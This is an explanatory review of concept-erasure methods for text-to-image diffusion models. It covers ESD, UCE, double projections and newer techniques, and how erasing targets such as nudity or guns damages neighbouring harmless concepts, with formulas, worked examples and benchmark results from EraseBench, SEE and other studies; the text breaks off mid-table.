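In June 2024, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and users quickly found that it often drew people with mangled bodies. A woman lying on grass became the best-known example. DIOcheng reported in *Girl lying on the grass*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that the older model SDXL could draw this scene well but the new one could not.

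Many users blamed safety filtering. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* quotes Justin Maier, head of the model-sharing site Civitai, who attributed the problem to the company's concern with safety. The reporter could not confirm this.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the technical paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describes how Stability AI filtered the training data to remove explicit content, near-duplicates, and pictures with low scores for visual appeal. Any of these steps could have made unusual poses rarer.

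In its *License Update*, Stability AI attributed the problems mainly to body poses and words that were too rare in the training data. It did not explain why they were rare, so the safety filter could still have been responsible.

Filtering may not have been the whole cause. Maier had said that Stability AI also filtered adult content out of SDXL's training data, yet users cited SDXL as the model that could draw the scene. One person in the Hugging Face discussion also complained about badly drawn furniture in living rooms, which a nudity filter would hardly explain, though others thought the model drew everything except people very well.

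Its successor, Stable Diffusion 3.5, suggests other causes as well. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reported that Stability AI announced the model with a picture of a woman lying on grass. For the medium-sized version, Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* describes changes to the architecture and training methods. Replicate's *stable diffusion 3.5 medium* page shows that this version was also trained on filtered public data, and recommends a particular way of generating pictures to make anatomy more coherent. The new filter may have been looser, but the company seems to have improved how the model draws bodies without giving up filtering.

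Safety training after the filtering may also be a cause, and would be closer to a true harm association. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* FAQ mentions "embedded safeguards" and training to resist attempts to create unsafe content. If that training taught the model to spoil pictures that resembled nudity, the model might also have learned to spoil pictures of clothed women lying down.

Two observations from users are consistent with this. Some got better bodies when they listed sexual terms in the negative prompt, which tells the model what to avoid. Another got a good picture by asking for "Grass growing on a woman", so the model may have been able to draw the scene. But these are anecdotes, and a model that is merely sensitive to wording could behave the same way. To find the cause, Stability AI would need to compare versions of the model from before and after the safety training,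 using the same prompts and starting noise. If the earlier version drew normal bodies, the cause would be the safety training; if it drew the same distorted ones, the cause would be the training data or the model's design.

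## Why erasing one concept changes its neighbors

Concept erasure, unlike a dataset filter, changes a model that can already draw the target and its neighbors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) divides the methods that alter a model's weights into two families. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights over many small training steps, while closed-form editing calculates new weights from a formula. The best-known examples, ESD for fine-tuning and UCE for closed-form editing, date from 2023, but researchers still use them for comparison, as in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

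### Training a model to steer away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, or Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs only the target's name and no training pictures. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. At each step, the copy in training turns noise into a partly finished picture of the target. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the target's name as the prompt and once without a prompt. ESD combines the two predictions:

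desired prediction = prediction without prompt − η × (prediction with target − prediction without prompt)

The part in parentheses is what the target's name adds to the prediction, and η sets how strongly ESD reverses it. The formula is classifier-free guidance with a negative setting, s = −η. If the frozen copy predicts 2 without a prompt and 5 with "nudity", then at η = 1 the desired prediction is 2 − (5 − 2) = −1.

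*FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = average of ‖new prediction with target − desired prediction‖²

The copy being trained makes the new prediction. As the loss falls, a word that used to steer pictures towards nudity starts to steer them away from it.

Gandikota and colleagues derived this from a goal about probabilities:

new probability of a picture ∝ old probability / P(target | picture)^η

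Here P(target | picture) is how strongly the original model connects the picture with the target. Suppose that value is 0.5 for a photograph of a nude sculpture and 0.01 for a landscape. At η = 1, the sculpture becomes 50 times less likely relative to the landscape. ESD trains this behavior only for prompts that name the target, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the change can spread to other prompts.

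Nothing in ESD's loss preserves other concepts, which *CRCE* (2025) identifies as a key limitation. How far the damage spreads depends partly on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the image. Using it to erase Van Gogh's style hardly changed other artists' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining layers, and it also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from other artists' work.

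They nevertheless recommended ESD-u for nudity, because a model can draw nudity when the prompt does not mention it. Kim and colleagues later got the opposite result with their country prompts, finding nudity in 43% of pictures after ESD-u and 14% after ESD-x at η = 3. Every prompt contained the word "body", which may have favored ESD-x because it changes how the model reads words.

Raising η removes more of the target but does more damage elsewhere. The ESD team erased nudity with ESD-u at three settings, then had a classifier identify pictures of ten ordinary objects:

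| η | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The objects included golf balls and churches, which are not neighbors of nudity. Strong fine-tuning can therefore also cause general damage. The test did not cover closer concepts such as swimming or breastfeeding.

ESD comes closest to producing avoidance among the methods that change weights, because it trains the model to move away from something it could draw. If the model also moved away from the prompt "breastfeeding", it would be responding to a harmless concept much as it does to the target. A bad picture alone would not prove this, because a model that had lost the ability to draw breastfeeding could produce the same result.

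### Rewriting the layers that read the prompt

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, which changes two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One turns a word's vector into a key, which helps determine where the word affects the picture. The other turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there. Calculating the new matrices takes less than a minute.

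The developer supplies a list E of concepts to change, each with a replacement, and a list P of concepts to keep. For each matrix, UCE looks for the new version W that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ over E of ‖W c − W_old c\*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W p − W_old p‖²

W_old is the original matrix, c is a target's vector, c\* is its replacement's vector, and p is the vector of a concept to keep. The sum over E is zero if every target now produces what its replacement used to produce. The sum over P is zero if every protected concept produces the same output as before. The researchers used "art" as the replacement when erasing an artist's style and an empty prompt when erasing nudity.

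Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the answer in one step:

W = (Σ over E of W_old c\* cᵀ + Σ over P of W_old p pᵀ) × (Σ over E of c cᵀ + Σ over P of p pᵀ)⁻¹

Here c cᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in c. The inverse exists only if the vectors on the two lists together span the embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most lists are too short for that, so UCE adds every coordinate axis to the list of vectors to preserve. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that adding the axes also helps preserve other concepts.

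However, the axes make perfect protection impossible. Together they cover every direction, including the target's, so UCE can't change the target without violating some of its instructions to keep things the same. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare the resulting compromise to a best-fit line, which need not pass through any of the points. They prove that if a protected concept still overlaps with the target after an adjustment for everything on the lists, the edit must move that concept by at least a matching fraction of the target's movement. According to *SPEED* (2025), these errors build up as the number of targets grows.

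### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a developer wants to erase "gore" from a toy model whose vectors each have two entries and a length of 1, and whose original matrix leaves them unchanged. "Gore" is (1, 0), "surgery" is (0.8, 0.6) and "hospital" is (0.3, 0.95). Because gore lies along the first axis, each concept's first entry is its cosine similarity to gore.

The simplest edit deletes gore's direction by setting the first entry to zero. Surgery becomes (0, 0.6) and keeps 60% of its length. Hospital becomes (0, 0.95) and keeps about 95%. In general:

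share of length kept = √(1 − similarity²)

Erasing a concept also removes the features it shares with its neighbors, as with Snoopy and Mickey Mouse. This can affect images of surgery even if nobody has labeled surgery as harmful.

Now suppose the developer protects surgery. Without UCE's extra axes, the formula can meet both requirements exactly by turning every vector (x, y) into (4y/3, y), which sends gore to (0, 0) and leaves surgery unchanged. But the list of protected concepts leaves out "wound care", which lies halfway between gore and surgery at (0.95, 0.32).

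| Concept | Similarity to gore | Length after simple deletion | Length with surgery protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wound care | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Surgery | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Hospital | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.59 |

Protecting surgery from the edit only partly preserves wound care. The vector for wound care equals 0.53 times the gore vector plus 0.53 times the surgery vector, so an edit that removes gore and keeps surgery leaves only the surgery part. Wound care then points in the same direction as surgery, and a model might shift from drawing a bandaged arm to drawing an operation. The same arithmetic applies in any number of dimensions.

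Protecting surgery makes the edit change hospital more than before. To erase gore without changing surgery, the edit can use only the part of gore that is perpendicular to surgery. That part has a length of 0.6, so the edit must be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as strong. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect on hospital because the stronger edit has no other direction in which to act. In 768 dimensions, many concepts would barely overlap with the edit's direction.

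### How far a list of protected concepts reaches

Zhang and colleagues designed their method, double projections, to protect listed concepts exactly by allowing only changes that have no effect on their vectors. Any combination of the listed vectors also stays unchanged. If "surgery" and "hospital" were both listed, a concept that lies between them would be protected, but one between "surgery" and an unlisted concept such as "gore" would not.

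If the list of protected concepts grows to cover everything near gore, it could protect gore too, because this kind of edit can't remove a vector that is a combination of protected vectors. Zhang and colleagues can ignore the weakest directions in a long list, which leaves more room for the edit but makes the protection approximate.

The list of protected concepts may need to be long. In the UCE experiments, Gandikota and colleagues erased 10 artists while protecting different numbers of others. The styles of artists on neither list stayed almost unchanged only when the researchers protected at least 500 artists. Protecting 500 was not enough when they also erased 500, and the average CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.3 to 21.1.

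A developer can compile a list of 500 artists by name, but there is no similar catalog of harmless pictures that involve blood or bare skin. Zhang and colleagues argue that a short list of close neighbors is enough because erasure mostly damages concepts near the erased one, but as with CARE, the developer still has to think of the right neighbors.

### Empty, distant and close replacements

Deleting a direction sends the target to zero, while UCE sends it to a replacement. For the simplest edit, with vectors of length 1 and no protected concepts, the damage follows a short rule:

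neighbor's movement = similarity to target × distance from target to replacement

If the replacement is at right angles to gore, the distance between them is 1.41, and surgery moves by 0.8 × 1.41, or 1.13. If the replacement has a similarity of 0.8 to gore, the distance is 0.63, and surgery moves by only 0.51. A synonym would be even closer and would barely move surgery, but the model would still draw gore. If the replacement is an empty prompt, the effect depends on how far the empty prompt's vector is from gore.

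In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested different replacements for erased concepts, using 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They generated 500 pictures of each concept before and after an erasure and counted how many had the correct label among a classifier's top five guesses. When they replaced "English springer" with an empty prompt, the model stopped drawing springers and became much worse at drawing other spaniels and setters. Most concepts in other groups hardly changed.

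They then erased one concept from each group with seven different replacements:

- A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was also the worst at removing the target.
- Two unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt.
- A broader category, such as "dog" for English springer, still harmed related concepts.
- Of two related concepts that were not synonyms, the better choice preserved the others best in all five groups. Examples were "Clumber spaniel" for English springer and "moving van" for garbage truck.

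An earlier paper, *All but One* (2023), had also warned that replacing a target with a broader concept can affect nearby ones.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, got broadly similar results with ten targets. They kept the erasure method and settings fixed and changed only the type of replacement. Replacements that overlapped with the target erased it least, while distant ones erased it more thoroughly but did the most damage. "Sibling exclusive concepts" gave the best balance. These belong to the same category as the target but can't be the same thing, such as another breed of dog.

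The SELECT team then built a tool that picks a sibling as the replacement and adds other siblings to the list of protected concepts. They tested it with SPEED's editing method on nine targets, including cats, bananas and Spider-Man. With a general replacement such as "sky", a classifier still recognized the target in 36% of pictures. With SELECT, that fell to 0.5%, and recognition of neighboring concepts rose from 91.6% to 92.5%. Because the tool changes both the replacement and the protected list, these figures do not show how much each change contributed.

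### Letting the program find the vulnerable concepts

In an earlier paper, *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), Bui and several of the same colleagues asked which concept a developer should protect during an erasure. They generated 200 pictures of each test concept and measured how far its CLIP score fell afterward. Erasing "nudity" clearly lowered the scores for "women", "men" and "person" but had little effect on "bamboo", "a photo" or an empty prompt. Many methods protect only a neutral phrase like "a photo", which helps little if the erasure would barely affect that phrase anyway. Protecting "person" instead preserved other concepts much better.

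Their method, adversarial preservation, looks for the most vulnerable concept during training:

loss = ‖new prediction for target − old prediction for neutral prompt‖² + λ × ‖new prediction for protected concept − old prediction for protected concept‖²

Before each update, the program searches for the protected concept whose prediction has changed most, which makes the term multiplied by λ as large as possible. It then adjusts the model to reduce the whole loss. λ sets how much protection counts relative to erasure. No one has to list the concepts to protect, because the program switches to a different one when erasure affects that neighbor more.

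The 2025 method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for a replacement instead. It uses a similar loss, but the replacement is also the protected concept. The search favors candidates that differ from the target and are sensitive to the edit. The preference for difference could otherwise lead to a distant replacement, so the search covers only the 100 concepts closest to the target in the text encoder. The method can also blend several of them.

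Both studies erased five object classes at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the other five, again using a classifier's top five guesses:

| Method | Erased objects not recognized | Other objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 95.7% | 95.6% |

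UCE did far worse here than in its developers' test, where erasing one class at a time caused no average loss in the others. Removing five at once is harder, and the set-ups may have differed in other ways. The classes are also varied, including churches, golf balls and a kind of fish, so the table is better evidence of general damage than of damage to close neighbors.

The nudity test used 4,703 prompts that often lead to unsafe pictures. A detector found exposed body parts in 2.4% of pictures after ESD, 1.7% after adversarial preservation and 1.5% after Adaptive Guided Erasure. FID on ordinary captions was 17.1, 15.5 and 14.2, respectively. These scores are averages, so they may not reveal damage to pictures of women, nursing mothers or patients.

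### Why "nudity" is harder to bound than "cat"

A model could in principle stop drawing cats and still draw every tiger correctly, because a picture of a tiger does not need to include a cat. Nudity is harder to separate from its neighbors because many pictures of childbirth, life-drawing classes and classical sculpture have to show bare skin. Erasing all nudity will therefore do some damage to art and medical images, however good the technique. A developer who wants to erase only pornography needs a way to distinguish it from other nudity, and the single word "nudity" does not provide one.

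Nudity is also harder to name than an object such as a cassette player. Bui and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that there are only a few ways to describe such an object, but a prompt can lead to nudity indirectly and in many ways. They therefore changed layers outside cross-attention, as ESD-u does. This change does not depend on the prompt's wording, so it may also affect harmless pictures of bodies that the developer did not think to protect.

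The same paper reports CLIP similarity scores that show how hard it is to remove "nudity" without affecting related concepts. "Nudity" scored 0.66 with "female breast", 0.61 with "feet" and 0.60 with "belly". Deleting the nudity direction would leave these three vectors with about 75%, 79% and 80% of their length. Part of the similarity is common to many phrases, since even "a photo" and "feet" scored 0.55. Still, a method that relies only on the nudity direction would barely distinguish "female breast" from "belly".

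Adversarial preservation did better, removing the more sensitive body parts while largely keeping feet. The researchers think this is because "person", a typical protected concept, is closer to "feet" than to "female breast". That result makes sense for blocking pornography, but images of breastfeeding depend on the breast, which the method removes.

Broad targets may also span many directions, as unsafe meanings did in Park and colleagues' tests. If the deleted directions are at right angles to one another, the share of its length that a neighbor keeps is the square root of 1 minus the sum of its squared similarities to them. If surgery has a similarity of 0.4 to each of four deleted directions, it keeps √(1 − 0.64), or 60%, of its length. Deleting one direction with a similarity of 0.8 would shorten it by the same amount, although none of the four looks especially close to it.

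Choosing a good sibling for such a target is also hard. A spaniel can replace a springer, but Kim and colleagues note that it is unclear what should replace "nudity" or "violence". Their own method trains the model to treat the target's name like an empty prompt, which is close to ESD with η set to 0. Adaptive Guided Erasure tried "model", "drawing" and "toy" as replacements for nudity. These may be reasonable choices, but they are much less natural than replacing one dog breed with another.

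Zhang and colleagues report in the SELECT study that after a developer erases "blood", a prompt with words such as "red", "wound" and "stain" can still produce what looks like blood. To prevent this, the developer would have to weaken those words as well, which people also use to describe ordinary medical care.

### From a matrix to a finished picture

The results above are theorems for a single matrix and a fixed set of vectors. A simple edit moves each neighbor in proportion to its overlap with the target. Double projections leave listed vectors and their combinations unchanged. These guarantees cover UCE's kind of edit and still matter for newer models because, as *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out, UCE works on any model with linear layers of this type.

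The guarantees weaken with real prompts because a word's vector depends on its position and on the words around it. The vector for "surgery" in a long sentence differs slightly from the one the developer protected. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With double projections, recognition of the classes they meant to preserve fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, although the theory alone would predict no change. With UCE, it fell by 6.7 points. On FLUX, they edited an earlier layer to avoid the problem with word positions, and the loss was 0.6 points.

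How a change in the vectors affects the picture is even less certain. Cross-attention compares keys nonlinearly, later layers transform the result, and the model repeats the process dozens of times. If the vector for surgery keeps 60% of its length, the model might still draw surgery well, or it might not draw it at all.

For fine-tuning, the geometry is at best a rough guide to how neighbors change. After one very small training step, the change in a neighbor's prediction depends on how much it relies on the same weights as the erased concept's prediction. But the ESD experiments used 1,000 steps, and this overlap can change during training, so no simple formula gives the final damage.

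Experiments support the main prediction that erasing a concept harms closer concepts more. Bui and colleagues found this in both of their studies, as did Saha and colleagues in theirs. But similarity does not fully explain the harm, because in the 2025 study, erasing one concept could harm a second much more than erasing the second harmed the first, even though cosine similarity is the same in both directions.

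Images of two concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells), got worse whichever concept the researchers erased, including nudity and Van Gogh. The original model already drew these two less reliably than the others. If weakly learned concepts are generally this fragile, filtering a dataset could make later erasure more harmful by leaving the model with few examples of neighboring concepts such as breastfeeding. Researchers could test this by applying the same erasure to two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered.

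## What audits of concept erasure have measured

If erasure does the most harm to the concepts most similar to its target, a model that can no longer draw cats should have more trouble drawing tigers than houses. Amara and colleagues at Google tested such predictions on generated images with EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. Saha and colleagues ran a larger test on everyday objects. Neither team was promoting its own erasure method, so their results are a useful check on developers' tests of their own methods.

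### Erasing cats and testing tigers

EraseBench covers four kinds of relation between a target and its harmless neighbors:

- They look alike, such as cats and tigers.
- They are artists with similar styles, such as Monet and Pissarro.
- They belong to the same larger category, such as goldfish and guppies.
- People often name them together, such as the sun and the moon.

Amara and colleagues used language models to suggest many of the neighbors and dropped any concept that image models already drew poorly. Google's Gemini wrote more than ten prompts for each concept, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten pictures from each prompt. CLIP then picked the name that best matched each picture.

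The team compared ESD and UCE with three newer methods. MACE combines an edit like UCE's with small trained modules, one per target. Receler adds small "eraser" layers to the model, and AdvUnlearn fine-tunes it. Receler and AdvUnlearn both train on prompts designed to bring the target back.

The table shows how often CLIP recognized the right concept. The figures for erased objects come from the look-alike tests and should be low, while those for the neighbors should stay high:

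| Model | Erased objects | Look-alike objects | Similar artists | Things named together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

Recognition fell most for neighbors in the same category as the target, such as guppies after goldfish were erased. With Receler, recognition of these neighbors dropped from 92.1% to 36.7%.

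UCE did the least damage to look-alikes, but this may reflect weak erasure, since the erased object was still recognizable in 42% of pictures. For things that people name together, however, UCE was the best of the five methods at balancing removal of the target with keeping the other thing.

Erasing a concept impaired similar concepts much more than distant ones. After Receler erased "cat", CLIP recognized 27% of the generated tigers, down from 100%, and 12% of the lynxes, down from 94%. It still recognized every house and hot-air balloon after erasure by any of the five methods.

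Even UCE could badly damage a single related concept. When it erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while recognition of bighorn sheep fell only to 96%. Few developers would have predicted that sheep would be affected so much more than bighorn sheep.

CLIP does not always make such fine distinctions correctly. With three of the five methods, it recognized seals in 67% to 74% of pictures after "seal" was erased, up from 53% before. Erasure probably did not improve the seals. CLIP may not have reliably separated closely related names such as "seal" and "harbor seal". The averages over many concepts therefore deserve more weight than the result for any one animal.

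Other measures support the main finding. For four of the targets, the researchers had Gemini write questions about each prompt and answer them from the generated image. The original model scored 77.6% on prompts that did not mention the erased concept, compared with 74.3% after UCE and about 68% after MACE or AdvUnlearn.

The pictures also looked worse after "cat" was erased. A program trained on people's ratings of generated images scored them for visible flaws, with higher scores meaning better pictures. The score fell from 88 to between 72 and 75 with UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn. Eleven people from the researchers' own institution then compared pictures from the original model with pictures from the UCE-edited one, in which neighboring concepts often remained recognizable. They tended to prefer the original for overall quality and for having fewer distortions, but were closer to neutral about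 which picture matched its label better.

Amara and colleagues write that the edited models seem to have forgotten concepts such as the tree kangaroo. Their scores show that the models failed to draw these concepts, but not whether editing had removed the concepts or only suppressed them.

The team found that adding unrelated concepts such as houses, elephants and boats to the protected list did not prevent visible flaws in the neighbors. Erasing a target's synonyms along with it worked better, improving the average flaw score for look-alikes from 71.9 to 78.3. When the researchers erased unrelated concepts instead of synonyms, the score was 71.4. A fuller description of the target may help a method distinguish it from similar concepts, although later tests of gun erasure suggest that this can also have the opposite effect.

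### Damage to everyday objects

Saha and colleagues' Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark uses 79 types of object from COCO. A prompt names an object and can also specify its size, color and material, as in "red car" or "small red wooden car". Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

The researchers tested ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn, RECE (which is related to UCE) and SPM (which trains small add-on modules). They generated four pictures per prompt, then used CLIP and three visual question-answering models to check whether each picture showed what it should.

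Before erasure, the judges found the concepts a method was supposed to keep in about 92% of pictures. After erasure, this fell to 65–68% with UCE and 53–60% with the other five methods. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1.

The edited models did worse on concepts closer to the erased one, as in EraseBench. This held whether the researchers measured closeness by the similarity of CLIP's text embeddings or by the number of attributes that separated two prompts. When they erased "blue couch", for example, all the edited models failed to draw a blue chair.

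The overall drop of 25 percentage points or more is harder to reconcile with EraseBench, where houses and hot-air balloons were unaffected. Most of SEE's objects are not closely related to any one target, so a drop that large suggests that the damage spread widely.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. An image of "a small red wooden bus" can fail on color or material even if the model still draws a bus, whereas an image of a "house" has few other details to match. The original model also drew houses and balloons perfectly in EraseBench. The trouble Bui and colleagues had with oboes and bell cotes suggests that erasure more easily damages concepts the model draws less reliably.

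SEE also measured how often erasure causes attribute leakage, the effect that turned a bird wooden after "bench" was erased. The test prompts gave an attribute to the erased object and none to a second object. Even before erasure, CLIP found the attribute on the second object in 35% of pictures. After erasure, the share rose to between 52% with UCE and 61% with SPM.

The researchers traced this in the model's attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that each word influences. In the bench example, the influence of "wooden" shifted from the bench to the bird. The picture still contains a bird, so a test that checked only for a bird would count it as a success.

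### The reply from newer methods

Several research groups that published methods in 2026 argue that better techniques can avoid much of this damage. Upman and colleagues argue this for CARE, which adjusts the direction of an edit to spare a list of protected concepts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TICoE, which uses pictures as well as many different prompts to learn what to erase.

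*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CeFlune. CeFlune finds the layers whose activity differs between a prompt with the target's name and an empty prompt, and fine-tunes only those layers.

*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the edited model on partly finished pictures that it produced itself. At each stage, the edited model learns to take the step that the original would have taken for a safe prompt. It is also trained to copy the original on harmless prompts.

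Each team chose its own tests of preservation:

| Method | What the team erased | What it checked afterwards | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Cartoon characters, artists' styles, celebrities | Mostly other characters, artists and celebrities | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| TICoE | Guns | Phones, cameras, umbrellas | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| TICoE | Tench (a freshwater fish) | Dolphins, whales, goldfish | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
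| CeFlune | An artist's style, apparently Van Gogh's | Five other artists and five ordinary objects | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| OPSD-Erase | Sexual content, wider unsafe content, ordinary objects | General quality and accuracy | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image |

CARE preserved neighboring concepts well in the cases it was tested on. Upman and colleagues measured preservation separately for each neighbor with FID, where a lower score means the pictures changed less. When they erased Bruce Lee, CARE's score for Tom Cruise was 5.9, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD, the method CARE builds on, and 71.2 for MACE. But when they erased Melania Trump, CARE changed pictures of Anne Hathaway slightly more than AdaVD did. The researchers copied the older methods' scores from the AdaVD paper instead of running those methods again.

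Experiments with CARE's protected list raise a problem for erasing unsafe concepts. CARE worked well when the list contained nothing related to the target. When the target was Bruce Lee and the list included concepts related to him, the edited model's pictures resembled him more, with a CLIP score of 22.9 instead of 17.2. The model also preserved Tom Cruise less well.

When a developer erases nudity, the concepts that most need protection, such as breastfeeding and figure drawing, are also among the closest to the target. CARE may therefore protect these concepts least well, though Upman and colleagues did not test it on unsafe concepts.

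### A camera after the erasure of guns

TICoE's developers chose neighbors that share a shape or a setting with the target. A photographer raising a camera, for instance, can look a little like someone aiming a gun. The risk is greater for methods that learn from pictures, because they may also learn to remove a pose or an outline. In Li and colleagues' tests, Co-Erasing, an earlier method that uses pictures, did the most damage. The table shows how often the edited models' pictures passed as the requested neighbor:

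| Model | Camera, after erasing guns | Umbrella, after erasing guns | Whale, after erasing tench | Goldfish, after erasing tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| TICoE | 92.1% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 94.4% | 75.6% | 59.6% |
| ESD | 68.3% | 92.6% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| Co-Erasing | 39.7% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 48.2% |

Some of TICoE's leads are too small to mean much. The camera percentages for the edited models appear to be based on about 63 pictures, in which case TICoE beat UCE by only three pictures. The goldfish gap is far too large to dismiss this way.

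The choice of settings is a bigger concern. Li and colleagues report that the preservation score fell from 92.1% to 74.6% when they used 100 reference pictures instead of 200, and to 71.4% when they halved the weight on visual information. They chose the settings that best balanced erasure and preservation, apparently using the camera test itself, so a developer who applied the same settings to another target might get weaker results. The tests also leave out closer look-alikes, such as water pistols and power drills.

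In another experiment, they gave the older methods the same long list of gun-related prompts that TICoE uses, which names the target in many ways. UCE's preservation score dropped to 39.7%, compared with 87.3% for cameras in the main test, and ESD's fell from 68.3% to 60.3%. Describing a target more completely can therefore make an edit more damaging to neighboring concepts. EraseBench found the opposite for synonyms, so the effect probably depends on how far the descriptions stray from the target itself, and a list for "violence" would have to stray far.

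CeFlune's results are more mixed. Before erasure, a classifier failed to find the requested style in 6.2% of pictures meant to imitate Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch or Warhol. After erasure, it failed in 22.8% with CeFlune, 37.0% with ESD and 12.8% with UCE. UCE again did better partly because its erasure was weak, removing the target style from fewer than half the pictures.

The classifier was also lenient, because it counted a style as present if the artist's name was among its top ten guesses. CeFlune did worse than ESD on a different measure, how well the picture matched the prompt. For other artists' styles, that score fell from 31.5 to 24.9 with CeFlune and to 29.1 with ESD. For ordinary objects such as apples and bicycles, the failure rate with CeFlune rose only from 0.7% to 3.0%. As in EraseBench, most of the damage in CeFlune's own tests was to concepts close to the target.

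ESD and UCE both harmed neighboring concepts in the EraseBench, SEE, TICoE and CeFlune tests, though UCE usually did less harm. Because separate teams found this, it is better evidence than any single score. The claim that newer methods largely solve the problem rests so far on tests in which each developer chose which neighboring concepts to check.

### What happens when the target is nudity or violence

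Some pairs in EraseBench are much closer to real safety work. Amara and colleagues erased "nudity" and tested the Venus de Milo statue, erased "bikini" and tested gymnastic attire, and erased "fight" and tested boxing. Other pairs include miniskirts and kilts, and blood and veins.

Unfortunately, they report these results only as a combined score for each group of pairs, and only for UCE, AdvUnlearn and Receler. The score is a harmonic mean of three percentages:

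score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Here a is the share of pictures that no longer show the target, b is the same share for rewordings of the target such as "naked body", and c is the share of neighbors that CLIP still recognizes. For the group containing nudity, bikinis, fights and guns, UCE scored 62.6, AdvUnlearn 58.3 and Receler 56.3.

The published score does not distinguish serious damage to neighbors from a simple failure to erase. A model scores about 56 if it removes the target and its rewordings every time but draws only 30% of the neighbors recognizably. A model that draws every neighbor correctly but removes the target and its rewordings only 46% of the time gets about the same score.

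Some of the pairs are also debatable as tests of harmless concepts. The Venus de Milo is partly nude, so a developer who doesn't want any nudity might want it erased too. "Weapon", the neighbor of "gun", is a broader category that includes guns. Boxing is a better test, because it is a kind of fighting that most developers would want their models to draw. A separate result for that pair would be more informative than the group average.

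Tests of nudity erasure can also count harmless images as failures. The tests of TICoE and CeFlune used the detector NudeNet and counted bare feet, bellies and armpits as nudity, along with breasts and genitals. A picture of a barefoot yoga student or a man in swimming trunks would therefore count as a failure, and a model could improve its score by never drawing bare feet. TICoE reduced detections to nearly zero on 4,703 prompts that often lead to unsafe pictures, and the TICoE paper presents this result as precise removal of nudity.

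The measure could be counting overgeneralization as part of that success. Bui and colleagues' 2024 study took the opposite view and treated the survival of feet as a sign of good preservation. Li and colleagues do show pictures of yoga and showering that the model drew after TICoE erased nudity. These examples suggest the model can still draw such scenes with clothing or discreet framing, but a few selected pictures cannot show how often it succeeds.

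The CeFlune evaluation used 200 ordinary COCO captions to check harmless content after nudity erasure. The average score for how well pictures matched their captions barely changed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 25.75 to 25.83, but fell from 25.37 to 24.88 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Like other averages over ordinary captions, these scores are weak evidence of how erasure affects images of swimwear, childbirth or surgery.

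OPSD-Erase targeted the widest range of unsafe content. Zheng and colleagues erased seven categories together: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of pictures that a detector flagged fell from 35.6% to 4.0% overall, and from 40.1% to 5.9% for violence. The average match between pictures and ordinary captions hardly changed. On Z-Image, a model from 2025, the overall share flagged fell from 12.2% to 4.1%.

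The Z-Image tests included GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the objects a prompt asks for, with details such as the right number and color. These are the scores after different erasures with OPSD-Erase:

| Version of Z-Image | GenEval score |
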